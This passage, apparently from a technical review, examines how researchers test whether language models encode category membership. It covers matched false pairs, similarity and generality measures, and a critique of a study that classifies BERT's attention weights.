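According to SPoSE, a bee is more similar to birds than a penguin is. A model that relied on this kind of similarity should accept the bee before the penguin. The word-sense vectors give a similar result for "vehicle", where a headlight scores 0.82 and a sled only 0.70. The headlight's high score probably reflects relatedness rather than similarity, because a headlight is part of a vehicle but not much like one.

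The researchers then divided the pairs for each category at the median similarity. For "garden tool", the SPoSE version includes these four cases:

| | High similarity | Low similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Member | shovel (0.83) | hose (0.72) |
| Non-member | spear (0.81) | ham (0.13) |

Pairing a shovel with ham does little to separate category membership from similarity, because both lead to the same answer. Hose and spear are more useful because the hose is a garden tool but has a lower similarity score than the spear. Rodriguez and colleagues set aside 1,018 pairs to test a causal intervention. The category member had the lower score in 482 of these pairs when they used word-sense vectors, but in only 347 when they used SPoSE.

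This design removes the clue that remained in the Weeds dataset. Each category word occurs in as many false pairs as true ones, so a classifier that uses only the word "bird" can do no better than chance. The words in a false pair such as (bee, bird) are also highly similar, so the pair controls for both similarity and the generality of the category. Regneri and colleagues need two separate counterfactuals to control for both.

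Regneri and colleagues keep the first noun fixed, while Rodriguez and colleagues change it. The ranking doesn't ensure that "bee" is as common or as specific as "robin". The similarity match also becomes looser for large categories. "Food" has 291 members, so the rule has to go about 145 places down the list of non-foods, and nouns that far down may not be very similar to food.

### Cost, precision and reuse

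Much of the work of building pairs from a taxonomy is cleaning them, even though a program can find sister terms in WordNet automatically. Baroni and colleagues kept only about one in seven of the pairs they extracted.

In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared language models with versions that had also learned from images. To build their taxonomy, they assigned WordNet senses to 1,216 nouns and checked the hypernyms by hand, rejecting those that were too abstract, such as "entity" and "conveyance". They dropped 315 of the nouns, many because their hypernyms were too abstract and others because WordNet classifies them oddly, for example by treating a bubble as a kind of ball.

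After more filtering, Qin and colleagues had 276 true pairs and gave each four false partners. For example, a model had to accept that a cat is an animal and deny that it is a vehicle, a fruit, a tool or a vegetable. Someone guessing yes or no at random would get all five right about 3% of the time. The false partners only had to be nouns that weren't hypernyms of the first noun. Nouns such as "vehicle" and "fruit" are general but not similar to "cat", so these pairs are a weaker test than those of Regneri and colleagues.

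Ranking objects by similarity is trivial once their vectors and category labels exist, but someone has to provide both. SPoSE covers only the objects in THINGS, so a new noun needs new human judgements or some way to predict them. The labels can also contain mistakes. If THINGS failed to list an object under a category it belongs to, the object would probably rank near the top of the non-members and enter the data as a false pair. A similarity ranking therefore needs checking by hand, for the same reason as a list of sister terms does.

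A taxonomy gives direct control over a noun's level but only a rough idea of similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues considered a similarity measure calculated from WordNet but decided against it because it gives the same score to all nouns at the same level below a category. "Eagle" and "penguin" would be equally similar to "bird".

Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, used both kinds of false alternative in one test. They showed pictures of 1,222 kinds of object to ten models that process images and text, and asked whether a named object was in the picture. For a picture of an aardvark, the false alternatives were a cougar, drawn from all the objects with a preference for those with high SPoSE similarity to the aardvark; a panda, drawn at random from the same category; and stained glass, drawn at random from all the objects.

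Of the three kinds of false question, the one based on SPoSE was the hardest for all ten models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model overall, rejected the similar object in all five pictures 77.5% of the time, compared with 92.1% for objects from the same category and 97.5% for random ones.

Belonging to the same category is therefore only weak evidence that two words are similar, at least in this test. The comparison favours SPoSE, though, because the task involved pictures and SPoSE similarity is partly visual. Regneri and colleagues also chose words with the same direct hypernym, and such words should be more similar than two random members of a broad category.

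Both methods produce pairs that researchers can reuse with other models. Qin and colleagues gave the same questions to 14 models, and Padmanabhan and colleagues used one set for all ten of theirs. If Rodriguez and colleagues had calculated similarity from each model's own vectors, their four models would each have had different false pairs. With a shared measure, however, two words may be similar in human judgements or in ALBERT's vectors without being similar inside the model being tested.

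The sentences of Regneri and colleagues are also independent of any model, but the sample they analysed depends on BERT, because they discarded every sentence in which BERT split one of the two nouns into several tokens. Another model would split different words, so a fair comparison between BERT and that model would have to use only the sentences in which both models keep each noun as a single token.

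## What does each match hold constant, and how is it checked?

A false pair rules out similarity as an explanation only if its nouns are about as similar as those of the true pair, and the same goes for generality. In the BERT study, each kind of counterfactual matches one of these properties and lets the other vary. The simplified table below also shows the unmatched pair from the opening example and, in the last row, a type that the study doesn't systematically include.

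| Pair type | Example | Are the nouns similar? | Is the second noun general? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | raven, animal | yes | yes | yes |
| Abstraction-matched | raven, person | no | yes | no |
| Similarity-matched | raven, crow | yes | no | no |
| Unmatched | raven, chair | no | no | no |
| Similar and general | whale, fish | yes | yes | no |

In the study's three sets, only the positive pairs have both high similarity and a general second noun, so these two properties are enough to sort the pairs. Suppose a program receives two numbers for each pair, s for similarity and g for the generality of the second noun, each either 1 (high) or 0 (low). It can label a pair positive if s + g = 2, abstraction-matched if g is larger than s, and similarity-matched if s is larger than g. The program would label every pair correctly without any information about what the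 nouns mean.

Comparing the sets two at a time doesn't help, because positive and abstraction-matched pairs differ in similarity, positive and similarity-matched pairs differ in generality, and the two kinds of counterfactual pairs differ in both.

Researchers have built hypernym detectors on just these two features. *Distributional Inclusion Vector Embedding for Unsupervised Hypernymy Detection* (2017) multiplies the similarity of two words by the difference in their generality. Vulić and colleagues tested a formula that uses word frequency as a stand-in for generality:

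$$\text{score}(X,Y)=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{f(X)+\alpha}{f(Y)} & \text{if }\cos(X,Y)\ge\theta\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here f is how often a word occurs, θ is the lowest similarity the formula accepts, and α is a small constant. If "animal" were ten times as common as "raven", the pair would score about 0.9. These scores had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with people's "is a" ratings, while individual raters agreed with the average of the others at 0.86. Still, the formula outperformed every other method in that comparison, including several designed for hypernyms.

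It would probably accept (whale, fish) too, because whales and fish appear in many of the same texts and "fish" is a broad, common word. To show that a model has more than these two features, researchers need false pairs of this type, such as (bee, bird) from Rodriguez and colleagues. The BERT study may contain a few by accident. For example, its abstraction-matched partner for (raven, bird) could be (raven, mammal), whose nouns are fairly similar.

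### Measuring similarity

The similarity measure that takes the least compute is the cosine between fixed word vectors. Each vector blends all the senses of a word, so the vector for "bat" reflects both the animal and the sports equipment. Two similar nouns may have a low cosine just because the texts mostly use one of them in another sense. These cosines also mix similarity with relatedness.

Vectors from a transformer depend on the sentence, but their cosines are hard to interpret. *LMMS Reloaded* (Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados, 2021) reviews experiments in which, in each of three language models, the vectors all pointed in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated words could have a high cosine. In other work it cites, the top layers reflected relatedness more than similarity. A cosine of 0.8 therefore means little unless it is compared with the cosines of other pairs from the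 same model and layer.

Sense vectors solve the problem with "bat", but they need examples in which someone has marked the sense of each word. To make the vectors that Rodriguez and colleagues later used, Loureiro and colleagues averaged a language model's vectors over such examples. Their examples covered 56.7% of the senses in WordNet. They filled the gaps in three steps:

1. If a sense has no examples, average the vectors of its synonyms.
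2. If that fails, average the senses that share its direct hypernym.
3. If that fails too, average everything in the same broad class of words.

Finally, they averaged every vector with one made from the sense's dictionary definition.

This procedure brings the taxonomy into the similarity score. If "raven" had no examples, its vector could come partly from "crow", because WordNet puts both under the same hypernym. A definition of "raven" is also likely to contain the word "bird", which would bring the vectors for "raven" and "bird" closer together. So a false pair with the same score as a true one may be more similar in ordinary text. That makes the test stricter than it looks, but nobody can tell by how much from the score alone.

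Gap-filling can also produce redundant vectors, and *Don't Neglect the Obvious* (2020) reports that it often did with an older set of examples that covered only 16.1% of WordNet. The larger coverage reduces this problem, which may be smaller still for the everyday objects in THINGS.

Sense vectors don't remove relatedness either. Rodriguez and colleagues report that "sea animal" has a similarity of 0.75 to "aquarium", a place to keep sea animals, but 0.70 to "coral", which is a sea animal.

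SPoSE vectors are less likely to have this fault, because they come from people's odd-one-out choices. But someone shown a crow, a sparrow and a ship may pick the ship because the other two are birds, so knowledge of categories can affect these scores too.

There is also a bias in how Rodriguez and colleagues added categories to SPoSE, by averaging each category's members. For a category with k members m₁ to mₖ, the product of one member's vector with the category vector c is

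$$m_j\cdot c=\frac{1}{k}|m_j|^2+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\ne j}m_j\cdot m_i$$

The first term compares the eagle with itself, and a bee has no such term, so true members have an advantage. The advantage is small for large categories. If all 28 birds had vectors of equal length and were equally similar to each other, removing a bird's own vector from the average would lower a score of 0.89 to about 0.88, or to about 0.87 in a category with 15 members, the smallest size in the data. Leaving each noun out of the average when calculating its own score would remove the bias.

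Measuring distance in WordNet requires no texts or raters. The simplest measure counts the steps between two nouns. In the small taxonomy from the first section, raven is one step from bird, two from crow (up to bird and down again) and three from organism. By this measure, crow is closer to raven than organism is, even though a raven is an organism and not a crow. Vulić and colleagues point out this problem for all three WordNet measures they tested.

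Step counts cannot rank eagle and penguin as birds, and they also make some pairs impossible to match. Only a noun and its direct hypernym are one step apart, so the only false pair that matches (raven, bird) is its reverse, (bird, raven).

### Measuring generality and frequency

The abstraction match uses sister terms to hold constant a noun's depth in WordNet, the usual measure of generality. But equal depth doesn't guarantee equal generality, because lexicographers divide some areas more finely than others. For example, WordNet has levels between "robin" and "bird", such as "passerine", that most speakers hardly use.

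Another option is to count the nouns below a category, but the result depends on what the database includes. THINGS lists 142 tools and only 47 plants, so this count would make "tool" three times as general as "plant", although botanists recognise hundreds of thousands of plant species.

Text offers measures that don't depend on a taxonomy. One is the entropy of a word's contexts, which is high when the word occurs evenly with many different words:

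$$H(w)=-\sum_c p(c\mid w)\log_2 p(c\mid w)$$

Here p(c|w) is the share of w's contexts in which the word c appears. A word that occurs equally often with 4 others has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that occurs equally often with 16 others has an entropy of 4 bits. "Animal" should have a higher entropy than "raven" because it is likely to appear with a wider range of words.

However, common words also have more chances to appear in different contexts. Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde (2021), in *More than just Frequency?*, tested whether such measures tell us anything that a word count doesn't. They took 106,397 hypernym pairs from WordNet, leaving out compounds such as dog and lapdog, and used several methods to guess which word was the hypernym:

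| Method | Correct, WordNet | Correct, BLESS |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more frequent word | 73.2% | 62.3% |
| Context inclusion (WeedsPrec) | 72.2% | 57.5% |
| Context inclusion (invCL) | 73.0% | 63.1% |
| Entropy of the word's own contexts | 71.8% | 58.6% |
| Typical entropy of its 50 strongest context words | 65.1% | 71.8% |

The inclusion measures check whether the contexts of the specific word also occur with the general one. On WordNet, these two measures and the word's own entropy mostly gave the same results as frequency, including the same mistakes. The last method scored lower there, but it was right on many pairs that frequency got wrong, and it was clearly the best on BLESS. It is a better choice than the other three for matching generality and frequency separately.

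Word frequency is easy to count, but the count depends on the texts and usually combines all senses of a word. It also can't replace a measure of generality, because picking the more frequent word as the more general one failed for more than a quarter of the WordNet pairs. Nouns matched on one property can therefore still differ on the other.

Vulić and colleagues also describe a measure based on how much the pictures from an image search vary, since a search for "animal" returns more varied pictures than one for "owl". It uses neither texts nor WordNet, but did about as well as the WordNet measures in their tests.

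Matching on generality matters, however generality is measured, because a probe can often predict the answer from one word of a pair. Klubička and Kelleher repeated their hypernym probe with only one word of each pair. It scored about 0.85, compared with 0.92 or 0.93 when it received vectors for both words, trained on ordinary text. The probe could predict most hypernyms from how likely a word was to be one. The other word did add information, because the probe scored higher with half of each word's vector (0.89 to 0.92) than with the whole vector of one word.

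### A worked balance check

A balance check compares the true and false pairs on the property that is supposed to match. For example, the previous section gave SPoSE similarities to "bird" for three birds (eagle 0.95, pelican 0.90, penguin 0.82) and three other things (bee 0.92, gazelle 0.87, cabinet 0.08). The mean for the birds is 0.89. "Cabinet" is one of the least similar non-birds rather than a random choice, but it can stand in for an arbitrary noun such as "chair".

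| False partners | Mean similarity to "bird" | Birds' mean minus this mean | Comparisons in which the bird scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| cabinet | 0.08 | 0.81 | 3 of 3 |
| bee, gazelle | 0.895 | −0.005 | 3 of 6 |
| all three | 0.62 | 0.27 | 6 of 9 |

Similarity alone identifies every bird when the false partner is "cabinet", but it does no better than chance when the false partner is the bee or the gazelle. If a model still treated the birds differently from these two, SPoSE similarity would be a poor explanation. As the last row shows, including some similar non-members isn't enough to rule out similarity as an explanation. Half of the false pairs in the full dataset are dissimilar by design, so similarity still helps to predict membership overall.

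Individual pairs can differ even when the means are equal. The penguin's nearest partner is the gazelle, which scores 0.05 higher than the penguin, while the eagle's is the bee, which scores 0.03 lower than the eagle. A full check would compare the whole range of scores for all 28 birds and all 28 non-birds. It would also use a second measure of similarity, because a bee that matches an eagle in human judgements may not match it in a measure based on text.

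The second noun is "bird" in every pair here, so its generality doesn't need to be calculated, but the first nouns need a separate check.

### Matching, binning and adjustment

Researchers commonly use such numbers in three ways. The first, pair-by-pair matching, assigns each true pair the closest false pair and drops true pairs that have no close partner. If researchers allowed a difference of at most 0.04 in the example, they would keep the eagle and the pelican and drop the penguin. The match would be better, but the result would apply only to typical birds.

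Binning keeps all the pairs and sorts them into groups, such as the high and low bins in Rodriguez and colleagues' median split. For the six nouns above, the median is 0.885. The high bin contains the eagle, bee and pelican, and the two birds average only 0.005 above the bee. The low bin contains the gazelle, penguin and cabinet. The penguin scores 0.82 and the other two average 0.475, a gap of about 0.35.

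Published examples from the real bins show the same pattern:

| Category and measure | High bin | Gap | Low bin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden tool, SPoSE | shovel 0.83, spear 0.81 | 0.02 | hose 0.72, ham 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Sea animal, sense vectors | whale 0.79, aquarium 0.75 | 0.04 | coral 0.70, rack 0.45 | 0.25 |

In each bin, the member comes first and the non-member second. These are single examples rather than averages, but similarity gaps can be expected to be larger in the low bin. A median split only separates pairs above the median from pairs below it. Half of the non-members come from the bottom of the similarity ranking, and few real members are that unlike their category. So if a model accepts more members than non-members in the low bin, similarity could still explain the difference.

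More bins reduce this problem. Bott and colleagues sorted their WordNet pairs into ten equal groups by how much more frequent the hypernym was than the hyponym. Frequency and the three measures that follow it were right almost every time in the first seven groups, less often in the eighth, and mostly wrong in the last two. If the pairs had been split into two halves, the second half would have mixed two nearly perfect groups with two mostly wrong ones, and its average would have looked mediocre.

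Statistical adjustment keeps all the pairs and avoids bins. Researchers fit an equation such as

$$\text{measurement}=a+b\cdot\text{true pair}+c\cdot\text{similarity}$$

where "true pair" is 1 for a true pair and 0 for a false one. The number b then estimates how much true and false pairs differ at the same similarity. Generality and frequency can go into the equation as further terms.

This works only if true and false pairs overlap in similarity. Suppose a measurement inside a model is 1 when similarity is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, regardless of category membership. For the four garden tool pairs, it would be 1 for the shovel, the hose and the spear, and 0 for the ham. True pairs would average 1 and false pairs 0.5, a raw difference of 0.5. Fitting the equation by least squares reduces the difference to about 0.06, which remains only because a straight line can't reproduce a sudden step.

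Without the spear, however, the ham is the only false pair. The equation then fits the data perfectly with b = 1 and c = 0, which attributes the whole difference to category membership. The fit doesn't reveal this problem, so researchers need to check the overlap before they trust an adjusted result. Even with good overlap, if the measure of similarity is noisy, b still includes part of the effect of similarity. The same noise weakens matching and binning.

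### The match in the BERT study is an assumption

Regneri and colleagues do not measure similarity, and they report no figures for depth or frequency. They treat the match on abstraction as an indirect control for frequency. Their assumptions are reasonable, but there are signs that the sets may not be balanced.

The sister-term pairs may be more similar than the hypernym pairs they are meant to match. In the comparison by Roller and colleagues from the first section, a noun's closest sister term was more similar to it than its closest hypernym was. In the BERT study, raven and crow may therefore be more similar than raven and bird. But Regneri and colleagues chose the most frequent sister term rather than the closest one, which could make the pair less similar.

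A single sister term also can't match hypernyms at different levels. Vulić and colleagues report the average similarity ratings in SimLex-999 for pairs at different distances in WordNet, which they compare with ratings for "X is a type of Y" from their own dataset:

| Levels between the two words | Similarity, out of 10 | "Is a" rating for nouns, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.62 | 7.99 |
| 2 | 6.19 | 8.31 |
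| 3 | 5.70 | 8.39 |
| 4 or more | 5.70 | 8.62 |

The last two rows share one average similarity figure. Small differences don't mean much because the two datasets contain different pairs, but similarity falls with distance while the "is a" ratings rise. So raven is probably less similar to animal than to bird. The recipe uses crow as the partner for both, so at least one of the matches must be inexact.

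The abstraction match has a firmer basis, because sister terms in WordNet share a level by definition. The pairs in this set probably vary a lot in similarity, from pairs like (raven, person) to pairs like (raven, mammal). If many are like (raven, mammal), the set is a better control than it appears from the table of pair types, since it would contain false pairs that are both similar and general. Regneri and colleagues released their data, so other researchers can calculate these similarities. They should use only the sentences that remained after the filter for split words, because dropping sentences could have changed the balance between the sets.

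## Does BERT's attention tell true category pairs from the counterfactuals?

BERT's attention mostly distinguishes true category pairs from the counterfactuals. Regneri and colleagues gave a simple classifier only BERT's attention weights and had it sort sentences into true pairs, abstraction-matched counterfactuals and similarity-matched counterfactuals. It got 75% right, compared with about 33% for guessing. They took this as evidence that BERT represents the "is a" relation in its attention. But a classifier that only detected how odd each sentence is and how similar its nouns are could do just as well.

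Regneri and colleagues presented this work in May 2024, when BERT was already more than five years old. The numbers below come from a small, early transformer and may not hold for current models.

### From a sentence to 144 numbers

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT by hiding 15% of the tokens in each text and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. BERT's attention therefore runs in both directions, so the update for "ravens" can draw on "animals" and vice versa.

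When a head updates token i, it gives token j the weight

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l)}$$

The query q and the key k are vectors that the head computes from the tokens' current vectors. The sum runs over every token in the input, so the weights for one token add up to 1. The formula leaves out a constant scaling factor.

For each sentence, Regneri and colleagues recorded one weight per head, which they call forward-looking attention. This is presumably the share of the head's attention that goes from the first noun to the second, such as from "ravens" to "animals" in "Ravens are animals". With twelve heads in each of BERT's twelve layers, every sentence gives a list of 144 numbers. They began with 3,425 sentences per set and dropped every sentence in which BERT's tokenizer split either noun.

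They write that they used BERT-large, but the grid doesn't match that model's dimensions. According to Devlin and colleagues, BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in all, while BERT-base has 12 layers of 12. The experiment therefore probably used BERT-base. Anyone who repeats it should try both models.

The classifier was logistic regression with standard settings. To separate two sets, it multiplies each attention weight a by a learned number w, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

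$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-\sum_{h=1}^{144}w_h a_h\right)}$$

The classifier has only 145 learned numbers, too few to memorise thousands of sentences, so it has to rely on attention heads whose weights differ fairly consistently between the sets.

### What the classifier achieved

| Sets compared | Accuracy | Guessing | What differs besides truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | .75 | .33 | Similarity and generality |
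| True and abstraction-matched | .88 | .50 | Similarity of the nouns |
| True and similarity-matched | .84 | .50 | Generality of the second noun |
| Abstraction-matched and similarity-matched | .85 | .50 | Similarity and generality (both sets are false) |

The second accuracy appears in the paper as "88.0", evidently a slip for .88.

Regneri and colleagues also averaged each head's weight over all the sentences in a set and plotted the results as heat maps. Overall, attention between the nouns seemed lower for true pairs than for either kind of false pair, but they judged this from the plots and give no averages or significance tests for the comparison. They suggest that high attention here marks a kind of surprise at an unexpected statement.

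### The argument for "more than similarity"

The classifier separated the true pairs from the similarity-matched ones with 84% accuracy. If attention followed similarity alone, the classifier should have confused them. Similarity therefore can't be the whole explanation, as long as the similarity match holds.

Regneri and colleagues infer that the difference between true and abstraction-matched pairs must also come from something other than similarity. That doesn't follow, because the two comparisons can have different causes. Some of the 144 heads might respond to similarity and separate (raven, animal) from (raven, person), while others respond to general nouns and separate (raven, animal) from (raven, crow).

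The researchers themselves raise the objection that the classifier may only tell sensible sentences from absurd ones. They reply that the two false sets are about equally odd, yet the classifier separated them with 85% accuracy. According to them, the sets otherwise differ only in how general the nouns are. They conclude that something beyond similarity and sensible content must be involved, but they don't claim to have found the pattern that fully explains abstraction in transformers.

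The reply is right that oddness alone can't separate the false sets if they are equally odd. But the sets still differ in similarity as well as generality, because a raven is much more similar to a crow than to a person. Similarity alone could account for the 85%.

Now suppose the classifier has two clues, the oddness of the sentence and the similarity of the nouns:

| Sentence | Odd? | Similar nouns? |
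|---|---|---|
| Ravens are animals. | no | yes |
| Ravens are people. | yes | no |
| Ravens are crows. | yes | yes |

Each row has a different combination of these clues, so the classifier could use them to tell all three sets apart without any information about generality or the "is a" relation. The results are therefore evidence against the classifier using only similarity or only oddness, but not against it using both.

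### Different kinds of oddness

Even if readers found the two false sets equally odd, a model might react to them differently. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, tested how three models, including BERT, respond to different errors. They took the vectors for tokens in 1,000 ordinary English sentences and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them at each layer. A token counts as surprising at a layer if its vector is unlikely under that distribution. They then compared normal sentences with three kinds of odd ones:

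- Grammatical errors, such as cats that "won't eating" their food.
- Semantic errors, such as cats that won't "bake" their food.
- Commonsense errors, such as a player who announces "Checkmate" and is getting good at monopoly.

The clearest results came from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Grammatical errors raised its surprise score in earlier layers than semantic errors did. Commonsense errors didn't raise the score at any intermediate layer, even though the model's final predictions identified them about as accurately as the other two kinds.

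Chess and monopoly are both board games, so swapping them is much like replacing one bird with another. "Ravens are people" may be closer to a semantic error. Neither example fits the error categories exactly, but the study shows that a model can process two kinds of error differently even if it detects them equally well at the end. The classifier could have separated the false sets by type of error.

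### Recognising the second noun

The first nouns are the same in all three sets, so they give the classifier no clue on their own, but the second nouns differ systematically.

The rule for abstraction-matched pairs makes this worse because it should usually replace a given hypernym with the same word. If "person" replaces "animal" for ravens, it probably does so for most other animals too, so many true sentences would end in "animal" and a similar number of false ones in "person". A few words must occur in both sets, since "tool" is a false category for a spatula and presumably a true one for a hammer, but the overlap may be small.

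Could attention weights reveal the second noun? The formula suggests that they could. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write out how a head computes queries and keys, by multiplying a token's vector by a matrix and adding a constant vector. With x and y for the vectors of the first and second noun, Q and K for the matrices, and b and c for the constants, the product inside the exponential is

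$$(Qx+b)\cdot(Ky+c)=x^{\top}Q^{\top}Ky+b^{\top}Ky+x^{\top}Q^{\top}c+b^{\top}c$$

The last two terms are the same for every token that the first noun can attend to, so they cancel in the fraction. Of the two remaining terms, the first compares the nouns in the same form as the probe of Cao and colleagues. An attention weight can therefore reflect how two words relate to each other, which a linear classifier on joined word vectors can't do. The second term depends only on y. A head could give "animal" a low weight whatever the first noun is, and the classifier could use this as a sign of a true pair. In later layers, x and y already contain information from the rest of the sentence, so the two effects are harder to separate.

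Lexical memorisation is therefore a serious possibility, and Regneri and colleagues describe nothing that would rule it out. They don't mention splitting the data into training and test sets. They report accuracy on "test sets", but they also use that name for the three sets of sentences, so it may not refer to held-out data.

A random division would have helped little, because each pair occurs in up to five frames. Suppose a fifth of the sentences were for testing. For a test sentence whose pair kept all five frames, the chance that none of the other four was in the training data would be

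$$0.2^4=0.0016$$

More than 99% of such test sentences would share their pair with a training sentence. A better test would put all sentences with the same second noun in the same set, either training or test. The classifier could still learn what general nouns have in common, as the earlier work on word vectors found, but it could no longer rely on particular words.

### Two missing baselines and an uneven filter

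An earlier study of BERT's attention shows what further controls would look like. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, trained a probe to find, for each word in a sentence, the word it depends on grammatically. In "the cat", for example, "the" depends on "cat". They compared several versions:

| Input to the probe | Correct |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 61% |
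| Word vectors and distances, no attention | 58% |
| Attention weights and word vectors | 77% |
| The same, with attention from a BERT with mostly random weights | 30% |

The 77% score is stronger evidence than the 61% score that attention contains grammar. A network that received only the words and the distances between them scored nearly 61%, while 77% is well above both the score without attention and the score with attention from an untrained network.

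The raven experiment lacks two baselines. The first is a classifier that receives only the second noun's word vector. If it also reached about 85%, the attention result would mean little. The second is a classifier that uses attention from a BERT with randomised layers, where the attention weights still depend on the words in the sentence but training has not shaped how.

The filter for split words may also have left the sets with different numbers of sentences. Frames 1, 3 and 5 use plurals, while frames 2 and 4 use singulars. "Crows" is rarer than "animals" and so more likely to split, so the similarity-matched set probably lost more plural sentences than the true set. If half of its second nouns split in the plural and no other noun split, it would keep an average of 3.5 sentences per pair, compared with 5 in the true set. Always guessing "true" would then be right 59% of the time instead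 of 50%. Regneri and colleagues don't report how many sentences remained.

An uneven mix of frames could also be a clue. The nouns are two tokens apart in frame 1 and six apart in frame 4, and Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that mostly attend to the token right before or after. Attention weights are therefore likely to reveal the frame. Adding up the attention going to the pieces of a split word and averaging the attention coming from them, as Clark and colleagues did, would avoid the filter. Regneri and colleagues knew of such methods but considered none standard.

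### Is high attention a sign of surprise?

One might expect a head that detects the "is a" relation to attend more strongly when the relation holds. Some heads in newer models seem to work like this. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) describes "relating heads" in which, for example, "fruit" attends to "apple". In that example the category attends to its member, whereas Regneri and colleagues apparently measured attention from the member to the category. They left out attention from the category to the member, which could be higher for true pairs.

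A token's attention weights add up to 1, so less attention to "animals" means more attention to something else. In BERT, this is often the separator token, which marks the end of a text. Clark and colleagues found that it received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Changing these weights would barely affect BERT's output, so the researchers suggest that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add. A low weight between two nouns might therefore mean the head is inactive. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warns against drawing conclusions only from attention between words if attention to special tokens like the separator matters.

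Word frequency is another possible explanation. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out special tokens, full stops and commas, they found a rank correlation of 0.28 between a word's rarity and the attention it receives in BERT-base. "Crow" might therefore receive more attention than "animal" just because it is rarer. Word frequency explains the abstraction-matched set less easily, because its second nouns were the most frequent ones available. Li and colleagues found that their surprise score also depended strongly on word frequency in the lower layers, and less in the upper ones. An average over all twelve layers could mix the two effects.

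How much a token contributes to a head's output depends on the length of its transformed vector as well as its attention weight. The head transforms the vector of each token it attends to, then multiplies the result by the weight. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the length of the transformed vector typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times its average. A noun with a weight of 0.10 and a vector at the short end of that range would contribute 0.078, while a noun with a weight of 0.08 and a vector at the long end would contribute 0.098. Frequent words tended to have shorter vectors, so a category word like "animal" probably adds less than its weight suggests.

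None of this disproves the surprise reading. One way to test it would be to check whether, among words of similar frequency, attention between the nouns rises as the probability BERT assigns to the second noun falls.

### Do attention weights explain a model's behaviour?

Regneri and colleagues refer to a dispute that began in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) objected to the habit of highlighting the words with high attention as the reason for a model's answer. They studied an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions and then combines the words with a single attention layer.

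"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, one of which is how much the output changes when the word is removed. Attention usually agreed only weakly with either measure. The paper then looked for different attention weights that would give the same output. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for the prediction, but very different weights that highlighted "was" gave practically the same result.

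Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the existence of a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had set the attention weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a trained model computes them with parts that learned to work together. So they trained complete models to give the same predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the new weights were less useful for guiding a simpler classifier of film reviews. Its F1 was .700 with the new weights, .905 with the original weights and .863 with equal weights on all words.

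Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe how the model reached its answer. They accept that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

The dispute doesn't affect the accuracies in the raven experiment. Clark and colleagues had already separated the question of what information attention contains from the question of why a model makes a prediction. Regneri and colleagues mainly address the first. They didn't have BERT predict anything, so there is no behaviour for the attention weights to explain. This also means that Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence doesn't help them much, since it concerns weights that a model learned for the task under study.

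More recent work on transformers also gives reasons not to infer an answer to the second question from the answer to the first. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased several language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24%, but GPT-2 and a small Llama model did no better at using their context. The evidence is incomplete because they confirmed the increase only for tokens five places away and measured the effect on behaviour at longer distances.

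A model's behaviour can also change with almost no change in its attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a certain word. Average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model followed the instruction and 0.011 when it didn't.

To find out whether BERT uses the differences between the raven sentences, researchers would have to change the heads involved and check whether BERT still ranks "animal" above "person" and "crow" in such sentences. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes two common methods, setting a head's output to zero or replacing it with its average over many texts. Regneri and colleagues don't report which heads mattered most to their classifier, so researchers would have to start with all 144.

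Testing one head at a time may not be enough, because if two heads do the same job, switching off either one changes little. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) found that around 5 to 15 heads were frequently active for each relation it studied, and that different relations shared some of them. Researchers would therefore have to switch off groups of heads and check that any damage is limited to category membership.

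## Does the signal survive reversed pairs and shuffled categories?

In the raven experiment, the true and false sentences end in different words, so a classifier could learn those words instead of the relation. Two other controls avoid this by building the false pairs from the words in the true ones. Reversal turns (raven, bird) into (bird, raven). Shuffling exchanges categories at the same level, so that raven goes with "fish" and salmon with "bird". In several newer models the signal survives both controls, but each still allows a shortcut. A probe can get reversed pairs right by detecting which position holds the more general word, and shuffled pairs right by picking the category most similar to the specific word.

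Both ideas go back to work on fixed word vectors. Baroni and colleagues made false pairs in both ways in 2012, and *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* describes classifiers trained with both kinds as false examples. The reversed pairs were meant to teach the direction of each relation, and the shuffled ones to stop a classifier from accepting any pair whose words were of the right type. With these examples added, precision for hypernyms rose from .95 to .99, but recall fell from .92 to .84. The replacement words in the shuffled pairs came at random from the same relation, so their abstraction level was not controlled.

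### How consistent was BERT?

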